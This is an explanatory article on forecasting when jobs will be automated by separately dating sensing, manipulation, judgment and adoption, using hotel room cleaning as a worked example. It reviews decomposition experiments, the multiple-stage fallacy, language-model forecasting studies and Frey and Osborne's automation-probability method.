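# Forecasting when jobs will be automated by separating sensing, manipulation, judgment and adoption

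## What it means to split an automation forecast

Automation forecasts estimate when machines will take over paid work. In a whole-job forecast, the forecaster considers an occupation as a unit and gives the year machines will do the job, or the probability that they will do it by a certain year. In a split forecast, the forecaster estimates separately when a machine will be able to sense what the job requires, handle the objects, and make the decisions, and when employers will find it cheap and trustworthy enough to use, and then combines the answers. The appeal of splitting is that evidence bears more directly on each small question than on the large one, but small errors can add up, and the list of parts may omit something.

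### One job in four parts

Hotel room cleaning is a convenient example because most people have seen the result and few would call the work complicated. O*NET, the US government database of occupations and their tasks, skills and abilities, classifies it under maids and housekeeping cleaners. According to O*NET OnLine, that occupation had 1,356,800 employees across hotels, hospitals and private homes in 2024, with a median wage of $16.66 an hour. The cleaners' tasks include replenishing linen, disinfecting equipment, emptying wastebaskets, polishing furniture and turning mattresses.

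Sensing, or perception, means recognising objects, people, speech and situations from cameras, microphones, touch or a screen. A cleaner has to spot a hair in a white basin, tell a used towel from an unused one, and hear that the guest is still in the shower. O*NET lists near vision, the ability to see details within a few feet, among the abilities the job requires.

Manipulation means grasping, moving and altering physical objects, including recovering when something slips or snags. Cleaners strip beds, tuck corners and reach behind toilets. In O*NET's survey of people in the occupation, 63% said they continually or almost continually use their hands to handle or control things, and 70% said they bend or twist that often.

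Judgment is deciding what to do when instructions or data do not settle it. For example, a hotel cleaner who finds a phone charger under the bed and half a sandwich on the desk would send the charger to lost property and probably throw the sandwich away, unless the guest is staying another night. O*NET's task list covers such decisions in one line about protecting guests' property and reporting damage, theft and found articles.

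Adoption is the step from a system that works to one that employers pay for, regulators allow and workplaces use. A hotel cleaning robot has to fit in the service lift and cost less than the labour it saves, and it has to be clear who pays if it breaks a guest's laptop. Adoption therefore depends on hotel owners, insurers and guests as well as on the machine's sensing, manipulation and judgment.

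A single task can involve several of these parts. Making a bed takes sight, dexterity and a little judgment, such as deciding whether a stain is bad enough to change the sheet. A forecaster who splits a job this way is therefore estimating when machines will have abilities that many tasks share, and can't simply assign each task to one of the four parts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster expects good enough sensing by 2028, judgment by 2030 and manipulation by 2034, and allows five more years for hotels to adopt the result. The simplest way to combine the dates is to take the latest of the three and add the five years, which gives 2039. Manipulation is then the bottleneck, the ability that machines master last and that sets the date for the whole job. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used "bottleneck" in a similar sense when they rated occupations in 2013. If laboratory news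 changes the sensing date by a year, the forecast stays at 2039, but if the manipulation date moves to 2031, the forecast moves to 2036. Someone forecasting the job as a whole might also have said 2039, but readers couldn't tell from that number alone which news should change it.

### Feasibility, use and employment

"Robots will clean hotel rooms by 2035" is an ambiguous sentence, and people who disagree about it are often disagreeing about different claims.

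An automation forecast may be a claim about technical feasibility, meaning that some existing system can do the task to the required standard, whatever it costs. Whether the claim is true then depends on the standard. In *半小时内搬行李、补货、理床铺，机器人在酒店场景赛里“预上岗”*, Cheng Liang (程靓, 2026) described for the *Beijing News* a contest that the second World Humanoid Robot Games held in a Beijing hotel in August 2026. Each robot had 30 minutes to deliver luggage, restock a room and tidy it. Restocking meant taking one towel, two pairs of slippers and two bottles of water from a cart and putting each in its place, with the towel flat on the rail. Tidying meant straightening the bed and dropping two dirty towels and one piece of rubbish into the right bins. Neatness affected the score, and a run under remote control counted for half as much as an autonomous one. A robot that did all this would have met a real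 standard, but the tasks did not include scrubbing a bathroom or cleaning rooms for a full shift.

The sentence may instead be about use, meaning that hotels have robots doing the work. Announcements are poor evidence for that. *World's First Robot-Run Hotel Set to Open in China by 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a plan for a hotel where Pudu Robotics machines would handle check-in, luggage, cleaning, room service and security. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reported that a San Francisco company was betting on humanoid robots for a home-cleaning service. Establishing use requires counts of hotels, rooms or hours of cleaning, which an opening date doesn't provide. The hotel that hosted the Beijing contest offers firmer evidence, but only of partial automation, in which a machine does part of the work and people do the rest. Its manager told Cheng that it already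 runs robots that carry items to guests' rooms.

The speaker may instead mean that fewer people will work as cleaners. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects little or no change in the occupation's employment between 2024 and 2034, according to O*NET OnLine. That projection could come true even if robots spread, for example if cheaper cleaning led hotels to offer more of it. It could also turn out too high without any robots, if hotels stopped cleaning rooms every day. Employment depends on demand, wages and guests' habits as well as on machines. The four parts of a split forecast cover only the use of machines, so forecasting employment takes a further step.

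### Why the parts may advance at different speeds

Dating sensing, manipulation and judgment separately is useful mainly if they improve at different rates. The best-known argument that they do comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their "thinking" programs in the early 1970s. Programs that only had to reason worked at roughly the level of a first-year student, while even the best robot-controlling programs took hours to find and lift a few toy blocks, and often failed outright. The gap remained when Moravec wrote. Two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University played grandmaster-level chess if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that found and moved ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

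People now call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Machines can struggle with things people do easily, such as seeing and grasping, yet easily do some things people find hard. Moravec's explanation was that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have become very good at it. Abstract reasoning, by contrast, is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. People do it badly without noticing, because until recently nothing else could do it better.

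*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) refines the argument by proposing that a skill should be hard to reproduce when it is old and being better at it also gave an animal a large advantage, so that selection acted on it strongly for a long time. Age alone is not enough, since basic communication is also old and computers pass information to each other far better than people do. Such skills vary little from person to person, and people mistake that low variation for ease. They call chess difficult because a champion is so much better at it than they are, but they don't see a gap that large in walking across a room.

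Room cleaning fits this description fairly well. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Maids and housekeeping cleaners* profile shows that in 2024, 71.3% of these workers faced no minimum education requirement and only 3.9% needed prior experience. Moravec's reasoning would place the job much later in the order of automation than a forecast based on required schooling, which would place it among the first. For the same reason, Erdil expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later than that of software engineers.

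The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) raised a serious objection in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He argued that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it appears true because of which tasks researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers ignore these and discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so what is hard for people seems easy for machines, and vice versa. Narayanan also pointed to computer vision, which was a standard example of a hard problem for machines until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013.

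The objection seriously weakens the paradox as a forecasting rule. A forecaster who relied on Moravec in 2010 to call sensing the permanent bottleneck would soon have had to revise. Knowing which ability is hard did not tell Moravec himself when machines would acquire it. He expected the first general-purpose robots, some of which would clean bathrooms, around 2000 to 2010, and in October 2026 a company was still betting that humanoid robots could clean houses. But the vision episode also supports the more modest assumption behind split forecasts, that one ability can advance quickly while another lags, so the paradox is still a reason to ask about each ability separately.

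Another reason for uneven progress comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, but any description they can give would also fit millions of other faces. Polanyi noted that the British police helped witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and that even then they used the picture as only one clue among others.

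Tasks that people can't explain are hard to automate if a programmer has to write down the rules. A bookkeeper can recite the rules of bookkeeping, but a cleaner can put hardly any of the rules for smoothing a duvet into words. Systems that learn from examples reduce this difficulty because nobody has to state the rules. Somebody still has to supply the examples, though, and written text is much easier to collect than data on how a wet cloth feels.

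Polanyi's point is also a problem for forecasters who split a job into parts. If cleaners cannot fully say what they do, any list of the job's parts, whether from O*NET or the forecaster, will probably miss some. Polanyi also held that nobody acquires a skill merely by learning its fragments, because the learner must also discover the knack of coordinating them. Something similar may be true of machines. The organiser of the Beijing contest told Cheng that the robots faced four difficulties: the disturbances of a real hotel, soft things such as towels and bedding, the balance needed to push a loaded cart, and the length of the chain of steps. The last difficulty does not belong to any single ability, so a forecaster who dates sensing, manipulation and judgment correctly could still set too early a date for robots to clean a hotel room.

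### What would count as a better forecast

Splitting a forecast takes more work, so it should improve accuracy in return. Accuracy can mean several things here, and a method may improve one kind without affecting another.

The simplest measure is the error in dates, which is the average number of years between when a forecaster said an event would happen and when it did. But many of the events will not have happened by the day of scoring. The scorer knows only a minimum error for those whose predicted date has passed, and nothing about the error for those whose date is still ahead. Leaving these events out would make forecasters who expected everything too soon look more accurate than they are, because the events that have already happened are the ones that came early.

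To rank jobs by how soon they will change, a forecaster only has to get the order right, not the dates. Suppose the forecast dates for three jobs are 2010, 2020 and 2030, and the true dates are 2030, 2040 and 2050. Every date is twenty years too early, but the ranking is perfect. A student choosing between trades could use such a forecast, but a government using it to decide when to fund retraining would spend the money two decades early.

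Many forecasters state probabilities instead of dates, and for these the question is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the events given a 30% chance, about 30% happen. The usual score for such forecasts, the Brier score, is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Take a forecaster who gives a 70% chance that a certain hotel chain will use cleaning robots by 2030:

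- If the chain does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs, and squaring the gap achieves this. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, her expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Her statement affects only the first term, which is smallest when *q* = *p*. Brier's original version added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale for yes-or-no questions.

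Brier's paper also shows why a score means little without something to compare it with. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, or 0.21 on the modern one. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, or about 0.095 on the modern scale, and the difference is the forecaster's skill. The comparison matters even more for automation, because occupations are rarely automated completely within a short period. If one occupation in fifty is completely automated over a decade, a forecaster who says 2% for all fifty gets a modern Brier score of about 0.02, which looks very good even though the forecasts give no information about which occupation it will be.

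A fair test of splitting compares a split forecast with a whole-job forecast of the same event, made at the same time and with the same information, and compares both with the base rate. If the events differ, both forecasts can be right even when their dates are ten years apart. For example, the split forecast might predict when hotels will use cleaning robots, while the whole-job forecast predicts when a robot will first manage to clean a room.

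## The arithmetic of split forecasts and the experiments that tested splitting

### The latest date decides

Write *S*, *M* and *J* for the dates on which machines become good enough at the sensing, manipulation and judgment in a job. The simple rule from the hotel example then makes the job technically feasible at

*T* = max(*S*, *M*, *J*)

and has employers using the machines at *T* + *L*, where *L* is the adoption lag.

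This rule treats every date as certain. When the dates are uncertain, the latest of three best guesses is usually too early as a guess for the latest date. Suppose each ability has an even chance of arriving within ten years. Suppose also that arrival is exponential, meaning that an ability still missing has the same chance of arriving in every year, here about 6.7%. The chance that it has arrived by year *t* is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/10). If the three abilities arrive independently, the chance that all of them have arrived is

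P(*T* ≤ *t*) = (1 − 2^(−*t*/10))³

The probability that all three abilities have arrived is one in eight at year 10 and doesn't reach one half until about year 22.8. A forecaster who gave each ability a median of 10 years, and gave 10 years for the whole job as well, would be almost 13 years too early by her own assumptions.

The independence assumption makes a large difference. If a single advance brought all three abilities at once, *T* would be the same date as *S*, *M* and *J*, and the median for the job would stay at 10 years.

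| Years from now | Each ability has arrived | All three, if independent | All three, if they move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 20 | 75% | 42% | 75% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 67% | 87.5% |

The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases in the table. Cheaper computing helps a robot to see, grip and decide, but a laboratory has to collect data on how towels fold, which it can't get from collecting text. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely gets a median of about 16.5 years. So forecasters can agree on the date of every part and still differ by more than a decade on the job if they disagree about what the parts have in common.

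The gap is smaller when one part is clearly the slowest. Suppose the hotel dates of 2028, 2030 and 2034 are medians counted from 2026, again with independent, exponentially distributed waiting times. The median date for the last part to arrive is then late 2036, nearly three years after the simple answer of 2034.

The number of parts also affects the forecast. If the forecaster divides each of the three abilities in two and again gives every piece an independent median of 10 years, the median for the job rises from 22.8 years to 32, although nothing about the job has changed. To keep the forecast the same, she would have to give each smaller piece a 71% chance of arriving within ten years instead of 50%, but the method doesn't require that correction.

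### When employers can redesign the work

Taking the latest date also assumes that the machine must do the job roughly as a person does it. Often it need not. A dishwasher cleans plates without picking them up and scrubbing them. A hotel might similarly change its beds and bathrooms so that cleaning them takes little dexterity. If such a redesign becomes available at date *R* and removes the need for skilled manipulation, there are two routes to the same result, and the earlier one counts:

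*T* = min[max(*S*, *M*, *J*), max(*S*, *R*, *J*)] = max[*S*, *J*, min(*M*, *R*)]

In the hotel example, a redesign ready in 2029 would bring feasibility forward from 2034 to 2030, with judgment as the new bottleneck. With the same five-year lag, hotels would use the machines in 2035 instead of 2039.

A second route helps much less when no single part is the bottleneck. In the example with three independent ten-year medians, adding an independent redesign with a median of 10 years cuts the job's median only from 22.8 years to about 19.1. Even a redesign available today would cut it only to 17.7, because the job would still need both sensing and judgment.

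### The multiple-stage fallacy

Many forecasters fix a year and ask for probabilities instead of dates. The chance that hotels use cleaning robots by 2035 is the chance that sensing is good enough by then, times the chance that manipulation is good enough given that sensing is, and so on through judgment and adoption. The rule is exact, but small errors in the inputs can produce a large error in the result. If four stages each truly have a 90% chance, the product is 66%. A cautious forecaster who rates each stage 15 percentage points too low, at 75%, gets 32%, which is less than half the correct figure.

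Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy in a Facebook post in March 2016. His main example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump about a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. At 50% each, he had a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

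That gap is better evidence than the nomination itself, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. It suggests that Silver hadn't asked how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to get through four stages. Yudkowsky argued that people who multiply stages often use each stage's chance as estimated at the start, when they should use its chance given that every earlier stage has succeeded. He thought that even people who know this rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

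He also complained that people forget that a stage may be unnecessary, or that there may be more than one way to reach it. Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the convention fight Silver had listed as the sixth. His other complaint was that people prefer middling probabilities. Anyone unwilling to say 95% can push the estimated chance of almost anything towards zero by listing enough stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more. Yudkowsky advised avoiding the method altogether.

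The same applies to automation. If robots can see and handle everything in a hotel room by 2035, robotics has gone well, probably with a lot of money behind it. The chance that judgment is also good enough by then should therefore be higher than it looks from today. This is the same dependence between dates as in the earlier example. A forecaster who multiplies three chances of 50% gets 12.5%, but if the abilities always arrive together, the second and third chances should have been 100% and the answer is 50%.

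Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied probabilities to estimate a low chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities had been conditional, as a footnote had said, and that he had considered other routes to revival but thought them too unlikely to matter. He conceded that it is hard to imagine properly a world in which several unlikely things have already gone right, and that his first version had contained so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. But he still thought the method was generally good, and gave the example of the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what share of people get through each step towards a purchase and multiplies the shares. He said these estimates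 do much better than guessing the overall rate.

The funnel is a favourable case because a business can usually measure each step on past customers, whereas nobody has past cases of hotels getting through the four stages of robot cleaning. A commenter on a repost of Yudkowsky's essay also pressed the point Kaufman had conceded. Kaufman's figures made it very unlikely that frozen bodies would stay safely frozen for as long as necessary. If they did, the commenter argued, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become popular and well funded, and that reason would also change most of the later probabilities. Another reader, who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, a large prediction tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time.

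Kaufman is right about the equation. The product must be correct if the probabilities are properly conditional and the list of routes is complete. Only experiments can show whether people can supply such probabilities.

### Experiments on estimating quantities

Most of the experiments concern quantities rather than future events. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five questions with known answers. Half the students answered directly. The rest answered a series of smaller questions, and the researchers multiplied their answers. To estimate how many Americans dropped out of high school in 1969, for example, these students estimated the US population, the percentage in education, the percentage of those in high school, and the percentage of those who dropped out.

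The researchers measured error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the estimate and the true answer by the smaller, so that a perfect estimate scores 1. Across 13 comparisons, splitting did worse once and significantly better nine times. The gains were largest where the students knew least. For the number of American families, which they knew fairly well, one group's typical error was 1.3 with or without splitting. For the pounds of tobacco produced in 1969, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split estimates.

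The students worked from lists the researchers had prepared. In a side test, 11 people who had to break up two questions themselves did worse on both than 11 who received a ready-made list, though the difference was not statistically significant. Automation forecasters nearly always have to make their own lists.

Nearly twenty years later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, looked for the limits of the method. They suspected that it works mainly by sparing people from working with very large numbers, which most people have no feel for. One example was a misprint in the 1975 paper, which gave an answer as 66.5 billion postcards instead of 66.5 million. Later papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it.

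In their experiment, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Six of the answers had seven or more digits, and the other four had four or fewer. The table gives average error ratios for some of the problems.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Error, direct | Error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
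| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Splitting reduced the error on five of the six large quantities and increased it on three of the four small ones. The median error ratio fell from about 27 to about 8.5 for the large quantities, which is closer to a threefold improvement, and rose from about 3.4 to about 10.5 for the small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong described the gain on large quantities as roughly twentyfold, but they subtracted the split error ratio from the direct one for each problem and took the median difference, 19.78, which is not the factor by which the error fell.

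The participants' ignorance alone can't explain the pattern. They rated their knowledge of wheat production and of Argentine immigration at 2.2 on a ten-point scale, yet splitting greatly improved the wheat estimates and made the immigration estimates almost ten times worse. The difference was that people agreed more closely on the parts of the wheat question than on the total, but disagreed about each part of the immigration question as much as about the answer. One of those immigration parts was the US population, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of about two.

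Splitting also made people slightly less overconfident, but their estimates were no more likely to fall within 10% of the truth. People who answered directly expected 39% of their estimates to be that close, and 11% were. People who answered in parts expected 33%, and 9% were.

*Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) gives a much more favourable summary. According to *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015), Armstrong, Green and Graefe found 16 studies of splitting, all of which showed better accuracy. In the eight that measured the gain, the error fell by 35% on average. But a study, like the 1994 experiment, can show better accuracy overall and still include problems on which splitting reduced it. Armstrong was an author of all four of these papers, so they are less independent of each other than their number suggests.

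In their own test, Tessier and Armstrong forecast sales of the US lodging industry for 1965 to 1970 by estimating the current level of sales and the later change separately. This cut the error by 29% with one method of forecasting change and 45% with another. However, they estimated the current level by averaging the government's survey with an economic model, while the forecasts they compared it with started from the survey alone. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra information rather than the splitting. That is still a practical benefit, because splitting a problem shows where extra information could be added. But the 35% average can't be read as the gain from splitting alone without knowing how each study made its comparison.

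Lawrence and colleagues were much more cautious in a 2006 review of research on forecasting by judgment. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes them at length. They found surprisingly little research from the previous 25 years and only a few studies that compared split forecasts with a control group's. They wrote that many proposals for splitting rested on "an act of faith". They also repeated other researchers' warning that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when the extra questions tire people out.

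One of the exceptions they named was a 1990 study by Edmundson. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), Edmundson built a program that guided people to pick out the trend and seasonal pattern in a series of figures before forecasting it. Their forecasts were significantly better than unaided ones and about as good as those from statistical methods. According to the forum post, however, separating a sales chart into trend and season is very different from multiplying the probabilities of several events, and the evidence for multiplying probabilities is weak. The post suggests that four forecasters could make 70 forecasts, some split and some direct, in under six hours.

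### When splitting should help

MacGregor and Armstrong gave three conditions for splitting an estimate: the whole should be hard to estimate directly, people should be able to estimate each part with a smaller relative error than the whole, and the errors in the parts should not tend in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

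A little algebra shows how demanding these conditions are. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so the errors of the parts add up. For three parts with the same typical error σ and correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the combined error is

3σ²(1 + 2ρ)

and splitting helps only if this is smaller than the variance of a direct estimate. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10. With independent errors (ρ = 0), splitting wins if each part is typically wrong by less than a factor of about 3.8. If the errors always lean the same way (ρ = 1), each part has to be within a factor of about 2.2. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, a paper from 1988, develops a formula of this kind for probabilities, relating the random error of the combined estimate to the characteristics of the component estimates.

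Automation forecasts satisfy these conditions only in part. The whole is hard to estimate, but whether the parts are easier depends on the job. Someone who can't say when robots will clean hotel rooms may not be able to say when robots will be good enough with towels either. The errors probably lean the same way, since a person who is too optimistic about AI will tend to give early dates for sensing, manipulation and judgment alike. The largest gains in the experiments came from breaking up numbers with seven or more digits. "Thirteen years from now" involves a much smaller number, so a forecaster has no reason to expect a gain of the same size.

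Dates also combine differently from quantities. In a product, an overestimate of one part can offset an underestimate of another, but when the forecast is the latest of several dates, an early guess can't offset a late one. Suppose all three abilities will arrive in 2034, and a forecaster's guess for each is equally likely to be four years early or four years late, independently of the others. Her latest date will be 2030 only if all three guesses are early, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it will be 2038. On average she is three years late, although her guesses for the parts are unbiased. If her three guesses were always early or late together, that bias would disappear, but every forecast would still be four years off. Combining whole probability distributions for the parts, as in the table of years above, is better than combining single dates, provided that the distributions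 and the links between them are about right.

### Tests on probability forecasts since 2022

Most of the newer experiments use language models, which can answer hundreds of questions in several ways without getting tired. The results of these experiments do not agree.

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, tested Google's PaLM 2 on events from a prediction market for Google employees. In one condition, the model listed what had to happen before each event, estimated the chance of each step, and used those estimates to inform its forecast. This gave a worse Brier score than asking directly for a probability, 0.190 against 0.122. Most of that gap comes from the mix of questions. Most of the events did not happen, and PaLM 2 gave low probabilities when asked directly, which scored well without requiring much forecasting skill. When Pratt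 and colleagues gave equal weight to events that happened and events that didn't, the scores were almost the same, 0.205 with splitting and 0.196 without. The split forecasts were better on events that happened and worse on those that did not, which suggests that splitting raised the model's probabilities, whereas the multiple-stage fallacy would have lowered them. But the model was not multiplying its estimates mechanically, so this is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky.

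Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 38 prompts on 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. Telling four models to break the event down, or to estimate the main components and combine them, worsened the Brier score by 0.007 and 0.008 respectively. Dividing the time before the deadline into periods improved it by 0.008. None of these changes was statistically significant. Two related instructions clearly worsened the score. Asking the models to start from a prior probability and formally update it on each piece of evidence worsened it by 0.030. In a second study with six models, an instruction written by expert human forecasters worsened it by 0.023. This instruction asked for two or three related statements and how likely the event would be if each were true, which is close to the conditional reasoning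 that forecasters must do well for multiplying the probabilities of stages to work.

These models answered from memory. Splitting looks better when each small question leads to new research. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each of 500 forecasting questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast using all of that material. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the split version was ahead in 94.4% of random resamples of the questions. However, the split version also drew on more research, some of it two days more recent. In a fairer control, the original question would have received the same extra effort.

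*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result for a mechanical method. The system first derives a base probability, from a quantitative model where possible. It then looks for evidence that the base leaves out, gives each piece a multiplier, and applies the multipliers to the odds. For example, a base of 20% is odds of 0.25, and two pieces of evidence with multipliers of 2 and 1.5 raise the odds to 0.75, or a probability of 43%. The method was tested on questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi that resolved in April and May 2026. On Polymarket questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.123 with this method and 0.134 when it searched the web and then chose a number (lower is better). On Kalshi questions, the scores were 0.087 and 0.103.

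The system of Cao and colleagues splits the evidence rather than the event, so its success is weak evidence on whether to divide a job into sensing, manipulation and judgment. Many of its questions also concerned share prices and other things with a natural statistical baseline, and the date of robot cleaners has no such baseline. Still, one of its steps would suit automation forecasts well. Before multiplying, the system checks whether two pieces of evidence have the same underlying cause, and merges, revises or drops them if they do. *ANCHOR* (2026) deals with the same problem by modelling the links between factors, because treating linked factors as independent distorts the final probability.

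*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports the opposite result on mechanical combination. Its forecasts were less accurate when the model estimated the strength of each piece of evidence and a formula updated the probability than when the model revised the probability itself while keeping a running summary of the evidence. Laying out the parts may therefore help even when a formula combines them poorly.

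None of these experiments tested forecasts of when a job would be automated. The human participants mostly estimated facts that the researchers could look up, and the language models mostly forecast events a few weeks or months away. To test such forecasts directly, researchers would need to randomly assign forecasters to estimate dates for either a whole job or its parts, then wait years for the answers. They could get results sooner by choosing narrow milestones, such as a robot making a hotel bed to a fixed standard within two years, but this would test forecasts of feasibility, not of adoption by hotels.

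## How task-exposure studies divide a job

Economists have divided jobs into parts for more than twenty years, mostly to find out which jobs a technology could affect, and they have addressed timing only loosely. They usually produce a task-exposure score, which rates how much the technology could do or assist with an occupation's tasks but doesn't by itself include a date. Journalists and governments often quote these scores as forecasts, so it matters how researchers construct them.

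### Routine and non-routine tasks

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane classified workplace tasks as routine or non-routine and as manual or cognitive. A routine task follows explicit rules that a machine can carry out. Stamping out car doors is routine manual work, and checking invoices against orders is routine cognitive work. Cleaning a hotel room is non-routine manual work, and arguing a case in court is non-routine cognitive work.

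Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and to make non-routine cognitive work more productive. Their model predicted no large effect on non-routine manual work. They gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of non-routine tasks. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, considered the predictions accurate for the past but doubted that they would hold in future. By then, software that learned from large sets of examples was making progress on both driving and reading handwriting. People's difficulty in writing down the rules they follow, which Polanyi had described, no longer determined what a computer could do.

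### Three bottlenecks and nine variables

Frey and Osborne argued that, with enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task that did not run into one of three bottlenecks:

- **Perception and manipulation.** Robots struggled to identify things in a cluttered room, handle irregular objects and recover after dropping something.
- **Creative intelligence.** A program could easily produce something new, but its designers could not state clearly enough what people would find valuable.
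- **Social intelligence.** Negotiation, persuasion and care require a machine to recognise emotions and respond sensibly.

Sensing and manipulation share one bottleneck in this scheme, and judgment is spread over the other two. Adoption does not appear. Frey and Osborne put the bottlenecks into a simple model of the economy, which in slightly different notation is

*Q* = (*E* + *C*)^(1 − *b*) × *H*^*b*

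where *Q* is output, *C* is computer capital, *E* is labour in tasks that computers can do, *H* is labour in tasks that face a bottleneck, and *b* is a number between 0 and 1. Computers can replace *E* directly because the formula adds the two together. They cannot replace *H*, and cheaper computers make *H* more productive. Since *H* includes labour facing any of the three bottlenecks, one is enough to keep a task in human hands. The rule that the latest date decides follows the same logic.

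To measure the bottlenecks, Frey and Osborne chose nine variables from O*NET. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others stood for social intelligence. For most of these, O*NET gives the level a job requires, with example tasks for different levels. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

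The study names perception as a bottleneck, but none of its nine variables measures seeing, hearing or recognising objects. O*NET has some variables that do, such as near vision. A forecaster who expects machine vision to improve faster than robot hands therefore can't use the nine variables to work out which jobs that would affect.

### From 70 labels to 47%

Frey and Osborne next worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to read O*NET's descriptions of 70 occupations and give each occupation a 1 or a 0. A 1 meant that state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data and some simplification of the work. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about, and 37 of the 70 received a 1.

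An algorithm then learned how the labels varied with the nine variables. It gave each occupation a score *f* and converted the score into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives about 88%. Frey and Osborne found the scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives similar scores to occupations with similar values for the variables, without assuming a linear relationship. They then applied it to all 702 occupations for which they had data.

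To check the method, they trained it on a random half of the labelled occupations, tested it on the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the algorithm ranked them correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 83% for a simpler linear model. This shows that the labels followed a pattern in the nine variables, but not that they were correct, because the test compared them only with other labels from the same group.

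Frey and Osborne allowed for errors in their labels, so the algorithm's estimates could differ from them. They had labelled hotel and household cleaners 0, but the algorithm gave the occupation a probability of 0.69. Waiters, also labelled 0, received a probability of 0.94, and surveyors, labelled 1, received 0.38.

Frey and Osborne's famous 47% is the share of US employment in occupations that scored above 0.7, which they called high risk. Another 19% was in occupations that scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% was in those below 0.3. The 47% is not the share of jobs that machines will take, and it depends heavily on the chosen cutoff. Cleaners, for example, scored 0.69 and narrowly missed the high-risk group. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found that the share rose to 64% with a cutoff of 0.5 and fell to 31% with a cutoff of 0.9.

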